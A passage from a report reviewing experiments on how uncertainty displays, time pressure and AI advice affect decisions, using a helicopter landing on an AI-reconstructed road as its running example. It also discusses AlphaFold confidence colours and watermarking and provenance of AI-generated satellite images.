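Students also tended to treat low probabilities as negligible. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, just above the break-even point, those who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. The few who described a cut-off said they salted at about 31% on average. The helicopter crew should divert at anything above 5%, but they may well read "vehicle 20%" as permission to land. Printing the limit beside the figure ("vehicle 20%, limit 5%") would at least show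 whether the figure is above it.

Wording can also shift choices when the numbers are the same. LeClerc recounts the classic demonstration, in which people choose between two responses to a disease that threatens 600 lives. When the options were worded as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Being the Decider* describes a similar test by Joslyn and LeClerc, in which participants decided whether to salt the roads before a cold night. The forecast gave either a 90% chance that the roads would freeze or a 10% chance that they would not. A display for the crew can avoid choosing a wording for them by showing both probabilities, "vehicle 20%, clear 80%".

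### Avoiding whatever carries an uncertain mark

Marking an area as uncertain can push people away from it even when it is the better choice. Hope (2005), in *Decision-making under spatial uncertainty*, gave 100 geography and surveying students maps of zones where an airport might go. Colour showed how suitable the land was, and a full cylinder marked that rating as certain, an empty one as uncertain. Working at their own pace, the students chose between two zones or said they had no preference.

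| Pair of zones | Chose the certain zone | Chose the uncertain zone | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rated in the middle | 87 | 2 | 8 |
| Both rated in the worst class | 18 | 21 | 11 |
| Certain "fair", uncertain "good" | 36 | 5 | 6 |
| Certain middle class, uncertain best of five classes | 18 | 21 | 8 |

In the first pair, the two zones are equally good on average, because the uncertain land is as likely to be better than its rating as worse. Nearly everyone still chose the certain zone. Hope suggests that people may fear a loss more than they value an equal gain, which could make many of these choices reasonable, including some in the last two rows.

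This explanation fails for the two zones in the worst class. The uncertain zone could only turn out the same or better, so it was the better choice. Even so, 18 of the 50 students picked the certain zone, and 11 considered the two equally good. The students who had used mapping software the longest chose the certain zones even more often than the other students did.

The maps did not define "certain" and "uncertain" numerically and gave little information about the consequences of a mistake, so a more informative display might produce less avoidance. But hatching on an uncertainty map is usually just as vague. Suppose it covers a road where the chance of a vehicle is 2%. With the losses used earlier, landing there has an expected loss of 0.4 and diverting has a loss of 1, so a crew that avoids every hatched road does worse here than one that ignores the hatching.

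In the second part of her study, Hope changed only the display. Students watched an animated boat approach a restricted zone and noted when they would turn away. Both the boat's position and the zone's boundary were uncertain. The four displays drew dotted lines round the likely positions, stated the accuracy in words, gave the probability that the boat was already inside the zone, or used graded shading. All four gave the same information, but the students turned at significantly different points. Hope and Hunter (2007), in *Testing the Effects of Positional Uncertainty on Spatial Decision-Making*, add that people understood the four displays about equally well. A designer who only checks that users understand a display will therefore miss differences in how they act on it.

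The shaded version also mistakenly showed the area definitely inside the restricted zone as white, when it should have been the darkest. One student pointed this out, and all the others responded to the display without question.

### Doctors with uncertainty maps

Two recent studies gave uncertainty maps to doctors working with AI output. *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026) describes a system that predicts what an MRI scan would look like after an injection of contrast agent, the dye that makes tumours stand out. Four radiologists with 5 to 15 years of experience evaluated 40 cases. Their findings on the synthetic images agreed with those on the real ones 69.8% of the time on average. Given a synthetic image and its uncertainty map, they would have skipped or postponed the real injection in 64% of the cases.

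The map gave radiologists guidance they could act on in 49% of evaluations, raising their confidence in 32% and lowering it in 17%. In the remaining 51% it made no useful difference. These percentages count changes in confidence whether or not they were justified. A radiologist who became more confident in an image that had left out a tumour would count towards the 32%, even though the map had left them worse off.

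In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025), four experienced radiation oncologists corrected outlines that a network had drawn for prostate cancer treatment, first without uncertainty maps and then with them. They worked faster with the maps and tended to leave the outlines alone where the maps showed low uncertainty. The final outlines were nearly the same either way. The network's outlines needed little correction even without the maps, overlapping with the corrected versions by 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Since the maps came second, practice may account for part of the time saved.

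Doctors can save time by skipping the low-uncertainty areas if the map ranks errors well. But when the networks produce the same wrong answer, the map shows low uncertainty there and directs the doctor's attention elsewhere, so the doctor could miss the error.

Doctors may also prefer less detail than engineers provide. The same study cites an experiment in which radiation oncologists and therapists preferred a map with two levels, certain and uncertain, to a continuous scale. A two-level map is quicker to read, but whoever sets the threshold, rather than the doctor, decides how much uncertainty matters.

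### AlphaFold's colours

Biologists have the longest experience with AI predictions that always come with a confidence display. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, which biologists call residues. The sequence serves as the measurement. AlphaFold also estimates the accuracy of its prediction for each residue, on a scale from 0 to 100 called pLDDT.

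The score predicts the result of a test that compares the distances from one residue to its neighbours within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) with those in the experimental structure. The test calculates the share of distances that match to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then averages the four shares. If 40%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the distances match at those four thresholds, the residue scores 75. In the developers' check on more than 10,000 protein chains, the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.76.

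The public database of AlphaFold predictions shows the confidence score in four colours. Dark blue marks scores above 90, light blue 70 to 90, yellow 50 to 70 and orange anything below 50. The colours are on the model itself, so readers don't need to compare it with a separate map. Many orange stretches are disordered, meaning the real protein has no fixed shape there. AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, drew such stretches as long loose ribbons, so the low confidence was visible even in a black-and-white printout.

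Specialists have built the score into their tools. Phenix, a program that crystallographers use to fit models to X-ray data, by default removes the parts of a prediction that score below about 70. But the score is easy to misread outside the database, because the files store it in the column where experimental structures keep the B-factor. A high B-factor means more uncertainty, so a viewing program set up for experiments can colour the most reliable parts as the least reliable. Even the highest-confidence residues, which the database colours dark blue, can be wrong. When crystallographers compared predictions with experimental data, they found substantial errors in about one in ten of them.

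The score for single residues also does not measure confidence in how the parts of a protein fit together. Two sections can both be dark blue while their position relative to each other is highly uncertain. AlphaFold reports this uncertainty in a separate chart of predicted errors for pairs of residues, so a user who looks only at the coloured model will miss it.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, builds its structures with a diffusion model. Its developers found that it invented compact, orderly-looking structure in disordered regions. The confidence scores for these regions were usually still very low, as they should be, but the loose ribbons that AlphaFold 2 drew there were gone. The developers added AlphaFold 2-type predictions to the training data, which taught the new model to draw ribbons where the old one did. They also changed how the program ranks its samples, to favour those with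 more exposed surface. These changes greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The developers restored the visible warning instead of relying on the orange colour alone. The equivalent for the road would be a generator trained to draw a plain grey block where a vehicle might be, rather than a realistic vehicle or empty tarmac. The picture would be less realistic than the best a generator can make, but a viewer could not mistake the block for something a camera had recorded.

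### Do these displays confuse people or cost trust?

People who publish charts often leave uncertainty out. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people read data, surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 prominent designers. Most saw the value of showing uncertainty, but omitting it was the norm. Their reasons included fear of confusing or overwhelming the audience, not knowing how to calculate the uncertainty, and worry that the data would look questionable.

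The fear of confusion is partly justified. Errors reached 63 percentage points in the seawater experiment, which shows how badly people can read error bars and violin plots. Redesigning the graphics does not always help. When 43 non-experts estimated storm paths from the hurricane cone and two alternatives, the alternatives neither changed where they looked nor improved their interpretations. A survey of Florida residents found few significant differences between the cone and new graphics that included probabilities of storm strength.

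Studies of maps are more favourable on the whole. Kinkeldey, MacEachren and colleagues (2017) reviewed them in *Evaluating the effect of visually represented geodata uncertainty on decision-making* and observed that researchers had proposed many ways of drawing uncertainty but had paid less attention to testing them. According to Scott's (2024) cartography textbook chapter, *Uncertainty and Decision-Making*, most of the studies in the review found that showing uncertainty affected how well people did a task. Accuracy gains were fairly common, and the extra information did not seem to slow people down much. There is still no consensus that showing uncertainty always helps.

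Even a familiar display can mislead people if it shows the wrong kind of uncertainty. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* compares confidence intervals, which show how precisely researchers know an average, with prediction intervals, which show how widely individual outcomes vary. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it than people who saw prediction intervals. Similarly, a program trained on thousands of farm gates could correctly report that 20% of them have a vehicle, give or take one percentage point, and a crew might take the narrow range to mean that the program is nearly sure about the gate in front of them.

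There is less evidence that showing uncertainty lowers trust. In LeClerc's experiment, groups shown probabilities trusted the forecasts more than groups that weren't, though their ratings were still below the middle of the scale. Students who saw only a temperature and described a cut-off said they salted at about 34°F on average, two degrees above freezing, so they were already allowing for forecast error without knowing how much to allow.

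That result may not carry over to pictures. Most people have seen a weather forecast go wrong, but most of the computer science students in Hofer and Böhme's study had never heard of neural compression. Someone who assumes that a sharp picture is a photograph will probably trust it less after seeing an uncertainty map. If half the detail came from the training images, their original trust was too high.

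## Decisions under time pressure

The helicopter crew may have only seconds to look at the reconstructed road and decide whether to land. In most experiments on uncertainty displays, people could take as long as they liked, so they may have read the displays better than a crew would with fuel running low and a casualty waiting. A smaller group of experiments set a deadline.

### Time limits and time pressure

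In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020), Korporaal and colleagues distinguish a time limit, which is part of the task, from time pressure, which is the stress a person feels because of the limit. A pilot who needs 10 seconds to choose a landing site feels no pressure from a 25-second limit, while a beginner who needs 40 may feel a great deal. Stress can also come from the way people talk about the task. In one route-planning experiment, messages that urged people to hurry made them report more stress and start drawing their routes sooner.

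Some stress can improve decisions by making people more alert, but extreme stress makes decisions worse. People under pressure tend to use fewer pieces of information, give more weight to negative ones and take fewer risks.

There are two rival predictions about how a deadline affects the use of an uncertainty display. The first is that reading the display takes effort a rushed person can't spare. The crew has to take in the picture, read the markings on it, and work out what they mean for the landing. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, describes an experiment that fits this prediction. People identified targets less well when an uncertainty symbol came with a written confidence level than when it stood alone, perhaps because the text overloaded them.

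The other prediction is that a display saves effort by showing people where to look. A crew with twenty seconds can't inspect a kilometre of road, but it can inspect the two stretches marked in red. Rose, Rose and colleagues, in *Effects of uncertainty visualization on attention, arousal, and judgment*, found that people pay more attention to uncertainty when it is built into the picture. In a driving simulator, a display showed drivers of an automated car how uncertain the system was. The results suggest that, with the display, drivers understood the situation better before an emergency and took over more safely. These drivers could watch the display before the emergency began, but the helicopter crew may first see the reconstruction and its uncertainty when it has to decide.

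An experiment to test these predictions needs people with and without the display, both with and without a deadline. Under the deadline, the display's benefit should shrink or reverse if the display takes too much effort, and persist or grow if it directs attention.

### Choosing a landing site

Wilkening and Fabrikant ran an early timed experiment on maps in 2011, which Korporaal and colleagues summarise. Participants had to decide which of six possible helicopter landing sites had a slope of less than 14%, using four kinds of map under low, medium or high time pressure. They did best under medium pressure and worst under high pressure, which fits the idea that a little stress helps. They did better with maps that coloured the ground by steepness than with contour lines, with or without shading. Wilkening and Fabrikant also confirmed earlier findings that people may prefer realistic-looking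 maps without making better decisions with them. None of the maps showed uncertainty, so the experiment shows only how deadlines affect map reading.

Korporaal and colleagues added uncertainty to a similar task. They asked 34 volunteers, none of them recruited for flying experience, to imagine being Swiss rescue pilots. Each map showed six possible sites, and the volunteers had to consider the slope and the distance to power lines, ski lifts and the injured person. If several sites were suitable, the closest was best. On half the maps, black dots covered areas where the true slope might be one class steeper or gentler than the map showed. Half the volunteers had 25 seconds per map, with a countdown on the screen, while the others had no limit.

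| Map and group | Chose a suitable site | Chose the flatter site farther away | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown, no limit | 90.8% | 30.6% | 26.4 s |
| No uncertainty shown, 25 s limit | 89.9% | 30.6% | 16.9 s |
| Uncertainty shown, no limit | 90.4% | 58.5% | 30.6 s |
| Uncertainty shown, 25 s limit | 86.3% | 65.4% | 16.9 s |

With or without the time limit, the dots roughly doubled the share of people who chose the flatter suitable site, which was farther from the injured person. Neither the dots nor the limit significantly changed how often people chose a suitable site.

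Three features of the experiment weaken the finding that accuracy did not change. First, the time limit apparently caused little stress, since a questionnaire before and after the task found no significant change in worry, distress or engagement. Korporaal and colleagues had set the limit from a trial with 11 people and suggest that future studies use a tighter one. Second, the task was easy, which left little room for a display to improve results. Third, few people took part. The 95% confidence interval for how much the limit changed the effect of the dots on the odds of a suitable choice ran from a fivefold reduction to more than a doubling, so the experiment could not rule out a large effect in either direction.

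The accuracy figures also leave out decisions that people failed to make in time. After the practice maps, the rushed group faced 255 maps and decided on 233. They chose a suitable site on 88% of those, or about 205. Failing to decide in time can also be a mistake, for example if a crew is still deciding when the fuel runs low. If missed deadlines count as failures, the rushed group's success rate falls from 88% to 80%, compared with 90.6% for the group without a time limit.

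Eye tracking gave some support to the idea that displays direct attention. When the dots were present, people looked longer at the map and its slope key, especially without a time limit, but spent less time on the key to obstacles such as power lines. A display that draws a crew's attention to an uncertain stretch of road may therefore also draw it away from a cable across that road.

### Loss aversion or reasonable caution

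Korporaal and colleagues attribute the move to farther sites to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Someone who refuses a coin toss that would win or lose them $100 shows loss aversion, because on average the toss neither gains nor loses money. Hope also suspected loss aversion in her airport experiment.

The farther of the two landing sites the volunteers chose between was safer, though. Korporaal and colleagues assume that a dotted slope is equally likely to be one class gentler than shown, the class shown, or one class steeper. The nearer site had an "acceptable" slope, so it had a one in three chance of being too steep. The farther site had an "ideal" slope, which would still be safe if it were one class steeper.

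Suppose landing on too steep a slope has a loss of 20, the same as hitting a vehicle in the road example. The nearer site adds no loss for delay, so its expected loss is 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7. Even for someone with no special fear of losses, the farther site is the better choice unless the extra distance adds a loss of more than 6.7, which it might if the injured person were close to death.

Hope's airport experiment gives better evidence of irrational avoidance, because some students rejected land that could turn out better than the alternative but not worse. But in a study by Kübler that Korporaal and colleagues cite, people choosing a house more often picked one in an uncertain zone. The stakes probably matter, as a disappointing house is less serious than a helicopter crash.

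### Fires, eruptions and unidentified aircraft

Some displays work better than others when people have to decide quickly. In 2016, Cheong and colleagues ran three experiments of increasing difficulty in which 180 people used information about wildfire risk to decide whether to stay or leave, and earned money for good results. The researchers compared five kinds of map with a written description. When people had enough time and no distractions, the kind of display made little difference. Under time pressure, they did best when different colours showed the level of risk, while text and simple boundary lines were among the worst displays. Korporaal and colleagues chose colour for their slope maps partly because of this result.

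The result suggests that designers can't rely on untimed tests, because displays that work equally well without a deadline may not do so with one. The wildfire experiments compared ways of showing risk, and every group saw some information about it, so they show which display people read best under time pressure but not whether people would have been better off without that information.

Some displays also make rushed people more cautious. In *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making*, Clive, Lindsay and colleagues tracked the eyes of 81 people near a volcano in New Zealand as they used maps of an imaginary eruption. Some maps combined all the dangers into zones from low to high hazard, while others showed the area affected by each danger separately. People who saw the combined zones felt more threatened, paid less attention to the map and took fewer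 risks when deciding under pressure. Maps for the early stages of an eruption, when much is still uncertain, took more mental effort to read.

This experiment changed how the map divided the danger, so the caution may have come from the simple coloured zones rather than the uncertainty. More caution may also be good or bad, depending on the threat. Clive and colleagues suggest using combined zones early on to catch people's attention, and separate areas later, when people need details for important decisions.

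Experienced professionals can become more cautious as well. *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (Riveiro et al., 2014) describes an air-defence exercise in which 22 air traffic operators had a few minutes to judge from uncertain sensor data whether each aircraft was hostile and how urgently to deal with it. One group saw the uncertainty shown as line thickness, transparent circles around the likely positions, and a number from 0 to 1 for the quality of each track. The other group saw the same data without these additions.

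In an experiment by Riveiro and colleagues, expert operators whose display showed uncertainty needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification of an aircraft, and did not take longer or report a heavier workload. This is evidence against the prediction that such displays take too much effort to use. But these operators labelled more aircraft hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority, while their rates of correct and false identifications did not differ significantly from the other group's. The researchers suggest that the uncertainty made them consider the worst case. With 22 people in two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. Everyone worked under time pressure, so the experiment can't show whether the display would have had the same effect without a deadline.

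### The right decision, wrong outcome problem

In all these experiments, researchers had to decide what counted as a good decision, which is hard when the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose the crew sees a 20% chance of a vehicle on the road, diverts, and later learns that the road was empty. The diversion wasted time, but it was the right decision. Cheong and colleagues call this the "right decision, wrong outcome" problem.

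Over 100 such roads, with the earlier losses of 20 for hitting a vehicle and 1 for diverting, a crew that always lands hits 20 vehicles and loses 400, while a crew that always diverts loses 100. A researcher who scores each choice by whether the road was clear would mark the first crew right 80 times and the second only 20, although the second loses a quarter as much.

An experiment on flooded roads, published by Cheong and colleagues online in 2019 and in print in 2020, shows how much the scoring matters. Its 58 participants were students with no training in map-making, who planned 48 routes each for an emergency delivery. The maps used six ways of showing how likely each road was to be blocked, such as red shading, warning signs of different sizes and blue stripes. For a route made up of stretches with lengths L and blockage risks p per unit of length, the chance of getting through is

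chance = (1 − p₁)^L₁ × (1 − p₂)^L₂ × …

A route with two units of road and a 10% risk on each has a 0.9² = 81% chance of safe passage. A route with three units and a 5% risk on each has a 0.95³ = 86% chance, so the longer route is safer.

The displays differed significantly in the risk of the routes people chose. On average, people took the riskiest routes with red shading and the safest with blue stripes. The displays did not differ significantly overall in how often a simulated flood blocked the chosen route.

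The experiment had too few routes to reliably detect small differences between displays by counting blocked routes. Each display produced 58 × 8 = 464 routes. If about half are blocked, chance alone makes the difference between two displays vary by about 3.3 percentage points (one standard error). Average risk was only 1.8 points higher with red shading than with lines that looked hand-drawn, a statistically significant difference. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that small by counting blocked routes would require about 12,000 routes per display. A route's calculated risk doesn't depend on whether the flood happened to block it, so comparing risks reveals much smaller differences.

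The flood experiment had no deadline, but the researchers timed people. People liked the shaded maps most and were fastest with them. They were slowest with the stripes, by up to 7.8 seconds per route, but chose the safest routes with them. Perhaps the harder display made people look more carefully. A crew with a deadline may not have those extra seconds, so the stripes could stop helping them choose safer routes.

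### AI advice under time limits

A reconstruction resembles advice because it gives the viewer an answer to accept or question. Experiments have tested what happens when people have too little time to question AI advice. They measure over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people solve logic puzzles about choosing a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, always with a short explanation. Some people saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Two clocks created the time pressure, one for the whole session and one allowing 60 seconds per puzzle. The puzzle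 clock turned red when time ran out, but people could still answer.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute sessions with and without clocks. People shown the advice from the start followed poor recommendations 51% of the time without clocks and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. People who had worked with clocks kept hurrying after the clocks were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second experiment, 316 different people worked either with clocks throughout or without them. Over-reliance on immediate advice rose significantly under time pressure, and it was higher than among people who had to answer before seeing the advice.

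Answering first therefore offers some protection, but it takes time. In the first experiment, people with clocks spent 56 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 39 when they saw the advice immediately. Accuracy was similar in the two groups. A crew that gets a finished reconstruction at once is like the people who saw the advice immediately. However, the puzzles were simple and fictional. The AI also never stated how confident it was, so the experiments do not show whether a confidence display would have helped.

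An experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is closer to reading a reconstruction, because it involved experts and images. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 microscope images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside the image. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others, probably because those images differed from its training images.

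The AI improved the experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells overall and partly offset the harm from the time limit. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a type of genetic test needs. The time limit did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

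The reason is how far people moved towards the AI. Researchers often measure this as

weight = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI estimate − own estimate)

Suppose the true share is 20%, an expert working alone also says 20%, and the AI says 40%. If the expert then answers 30%, the weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5 and the answer has crossed the 25% line. If a rushed expert answers 34%, the weight is 0.7. Each counts as one switch, but the error is 14 points instead of 10. Using a statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts nearly as much as their own, and that its influence increased under time pressure. More experienced experts, and those who had been more confident in their own estimates, relied on it less.

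The AI assistance always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The AI gave a single percentage with no range, like a reconstruction without an uncertainty map. The experiment shows how much people in a hurry rely on AI output with no stated uncertainty, which is the problem that uncertainty displays are meant to solve.

### When people use a confidence display

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested confidence displays under the shortest deadline. Soldiers in virtual reality saw a figure walking towards them and had to identify it as friend or enemy from its camouflage, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. In two of the three rounds, a simulated AI showed how likely the figure was to be an enemy, using either a bar or a row of ten dots, and updated the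 estimate ten times a second. The analysis covers 29 of the 36 soldiers who took part. They took 3.3 seconds per decision on average.

The display had little effect on the overall error rate, but it changed the kind of error. Soldiers are trained to avoid shooting their own side, and without the AI estimate they seldom mistook a figure for an enemy when the camouflage was clear. Among distant figures with clear camouflage, 18% of "enemy" calls were wrong without the estimate and 33% with the dots. The ranges around these percentages overlap (6% to 34% and 20% to 47%), so the size of the change is uncertain. The display made no such difference for nearby figures, which the soldiers could see well. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the AI more when they couldn't see the target well themselves.

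Other experiments suggest that people rely more on AI when they are unsure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people solving visual puzzles adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. Time pressure could therefore increase reliance by leaving people too little time to form a view.

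Showing the AI's confidence can reduce over-reliance. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw how confident the AI was followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while detailed explanations of its reasoning hardly changed how much they relied on it. By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with about 200 people in which explaining the AI's uncertainty made no difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 both with an explanation of the uncertainty and with no explanation, and how much they said they relied on the AI did not differ significantly. They did feel slightly more confident when the AI was more certain (5.87 compared with 5.68 among those who saw the uncertainty explained), so they had not ignored its certainty altogether.

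These results are compatible because people can use a number that changes from case to case to judge when to be careful, whereas an explanation of where the doubt comes from may not help them do so. The second experiment also measured self-reported reliance, which can differ from actual reliance. Both experiments compared kinds of advice rather than rushed and unhurried people, so neither shows that a confidence number works under a deadline.

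Taking more time does not always improve judgment. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were generally better at rejecting wrong AI advice, but they also rejected more correct advice. People facing higher stakes took longer to decide and tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong, although this difference was not significant. Someone afraid of making a serious mistake may use the extra time to convince themselves that the AI is right.

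### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. The volunteers with landing maps chose among six sites and could avoid the uncertain ones, while the soldiers had to judge a single figure with no safe alternative. The deadlines also ranged from seconds to minutes. Research on automation is just as divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on machines under time limits and another in which they relied less. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which the effect varied with the task and with when the time pressure began.

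Static and animated displays may also differ more under a deadline. As calculated earlier, the crew would need about 100 frames, or 40 seconds, to gauge a 20% chance of a vehicle. In the 3.3 seconds that the soldiers took, the crew could watch about eight frames, and there is a 17% chance that none of the eight would show the vehicle. In 16.9 seconds, the average for the rushed volunteers with landing maps, the crew could watch 42 frames if they looked at nothing else. The DST Group review found that animated displays of uncertainty were generally less effective than static ones for making decisions.

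Most of the samples are too small to settle the matter. Riveiro and colleagues tested 22 operators, Rosbach and colleagues 28 pathology experts, and Korporaal and colleagues 34 volunteers. Specialists are hard to recruit in large numbers, but experiments this small will often find no significant difference even when a display helps.

The experiments also measured performance differently. Landing at a farther site counted as a correct answer in one experiment and would have counted as a delay in another. Labeling more aircraft "hostile" can improve protection or put airliners in more danger. The experiments agree most clearly that uncertainty displays can change what people choose even when their accuracy stays the same. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which few of the experiments specified.

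### A test with fabricated detail

None of these experiments asked people to decide under a deadline using a realistic AI reconstruction that contained fabricated detail. The uncertainty was in measured slopes, sensor tracks, forecasts or an AI's estimate, values that everyone knew to be estimates. Slope maps and hazard zones are also visibly diagrams, whereas a reconstructed road looks like a photograph, so the uncertainty display has to counteract a convincing picture of an empty road. The pathology experiment came closest, but its images were real and only the AI's percentages could be wrong.

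An experiment to fill this gap could start with sharp aerial photographs of roads, some with a vehicle and some without. Researchers would average them into coarse pixels and have a generative system reconstruct them, so they would know when the system had added or removed a vehicle. Participants would decide whether to land. One group would see only the reconstruction, another would see it with red shading over the uncertain areas, and a third would see it with a stated probability and a limit, such as "vehicle 20%, limit 5%". Half of each group would have a deadline, set by a trial run, and measurements such as skin conductance, which Korporaal and colleagues recommend, would show whether it caused stress.

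The roads should include some where landing is the right choice. Suppose half have a 20% chance of a vehicle and half have a 2% chance, with vehicles actually present at those rates. Scoring each choice by its expected loss would avoid the problem of lucky and unlucky outcomes:

| Participant's rule | Loss on a 20% road | Loss on a 2% road | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always land | 4.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
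| Always divert | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Land only below the 5% limit | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The researchers would assign a preset loss to anyone who fails to decide in time and keep that person in the results. Without the 2% roads, a display that frightened people away from every landing would look perfect.

The experiment would need far more decisions than most of the earlier ones. Suppose that people who see only the picture land on 60% of the risky roads, and a display cuts this to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 170 decisions in each of two groups. To detect an equally large change in the display's effect under a deadline, they would need about 350 in each of four groups, or 1,400 in total. Decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, which raises the number further. Since few rescue crews would be available, researchers could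 run the full experiment with trained volunteers and then check the main result with a smaller number of pilots.

Where people land would distinguish the two predictions. If reading the display takes too much effort, rushed people who have it would land on the 20% roads about as often as those without it. If it directs their attention well, they would land there less often and still land on the 2% roads. If they diverted from both, the display would only be making them avoid anything with a warning.

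## Labels, provenance and access to the original measurement

An uncertainty display helps only if somebody has estimated the uncertainty and the estimate reaches the person making the decision. Most pictures are shared without an estimate. Technology companies, publishers and courts have put more work into labels, records of a picture's history, and access to the original than into uncertainty displays.

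### Four messages about one road

Suppose the helicopter crew receives a crisp picture of an empty road, enlarged from one coarse satellite pixel. The picture could come with any of four messages.

| Message | What the crew receives | What it does for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI was used | "Made with AI" | It is the same for every enlarged image, so it cannot separate this road from a safer one |
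| Where the file came from and how it changed | "Satellite image, taken Tuesday, 10-metre pixels, enlarged by program X" | A crew that knows the size of a vehicle can work out that the satellite could not have shown one |
| This region is uncertain | "Vehicle by the gate: 20%, limit 5%" | The crew diverts |
| The raw measurement | One grey square with the value 100 | It shows that no detail was recorded, but does not give the 20% |

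The landing experiment sketched earlier, with its mix of 20% and 2% roads, shows how much a crew loses when it has a "made with AI" label but not the probabilities. A crew that ignores the label lands everywhere and loses 2.2 per road on average. A crew that distrusts every labelled picture always diverts and loses 1.0. Only a crew that sees the probabilities can land on just the safer roads, which reduces the average loss to 0.7.

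Both kinds of road would also have the same file history if they came from the same satellite and program. The file history can still change the choice, because it distinguishes an enlarged satellite pixel from a drone photograph taken that morning, in which a vehicle would be visible.

A pilot has little use for the grey square, but an analyst may need it. If a disaster has left rubble on the roads and the program never trained on rubble, the 20% is useless. The analyst can then run the original pixel through a better program, but not if only the finished picture was kept.

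### An invisible mark in every image

Google Earth's image-generation tool, which Henk van Ess used to add a nuclear reactor to a real landscape, was a public test of the "AI was used" message. Google launched the tool on 30 July 2026 and withdrew it the next day. According to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, the tool used the user's current map view as the base for the new image, so the results mixed real ground with invented objects. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that the broadcaster's journalists easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol.

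Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quotes Google's defence that the images carried watermarks and never appeared in the main Google Earth for others to see. One watermark was visible, but Tech Brew notes that it was easy to crop out. The other, SynthID, is invisible, and a viewer has to ask Google's Gemini chatbot or use Google Lens to find it.

An invisible watermark spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture. In a simple version, the program raises or lowers each pixel by one brightness unit according to a secret list of plus and minus signs. To find the mark, a checker multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by its secret sign and averages the results. In a picture without the mark, the pluses and minuses cancel, and the average lands near zero, typically within

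σ / √N

where σ is the spread of the pixel values and N is the number of pixels. With a spread of 50 and a million pixels, this is 0.05. A marked picture averages about 1, which is 20 times as large, so the checker can hardly miss it. Compression that wiped out half the mark would still leave it 10 times as large. But in a crop of 50 × 50 pixels the chance variation is also 1, and the mark disappears into it. Google's system uses trained networks instead of a fixed list of signs, but it too hides a weak signal in many pixels.

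The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch* describes SynthID as designed to survive screenshots and compression, and sometimes it does. Gizmodo reports that Gemini found the mark in every one of a set of fake photographs that went viral in November 2025. But Google's own checking tool found no SynthID in van Ess's images, according to BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, and a commercial detector called Hive gave one of them a score of 1% for AI generation. Van Ess had posted his fakes as a screen recording, which might have damaged the mark, but the cause is not clear. BBC Verify also got Gemini to call fakes it had made itself real.

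Finding no mark is weak evidence even when the checker works well, because Gemini recognises only images from Google's AI, as Digital Camera World's *Google’s AI will now both create fake images and help detect them* points out. Suppose that half of the suspicious pictures a newsroom receives are fake, that Google's tools made 30% of the fakes, and that the checker finds the mark in 90% of those. The chance that a picture without a mark is fake is then

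0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5) = 42%

The newsroom started at 50%, so the check has told it very little.

Viewers also have to do the checking themselves, and a crew with twenty seconds won't do it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) argues that a casual observer who comes across a striking satellite image will not go to the trouble.

Detecting a watermark does not show which parts of the picture are invented, because the generator watermarks everything it draws, including the fields and roads it copied correctly from the real map.

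### Signed records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for the second message, the history of a file. It works in four steps:

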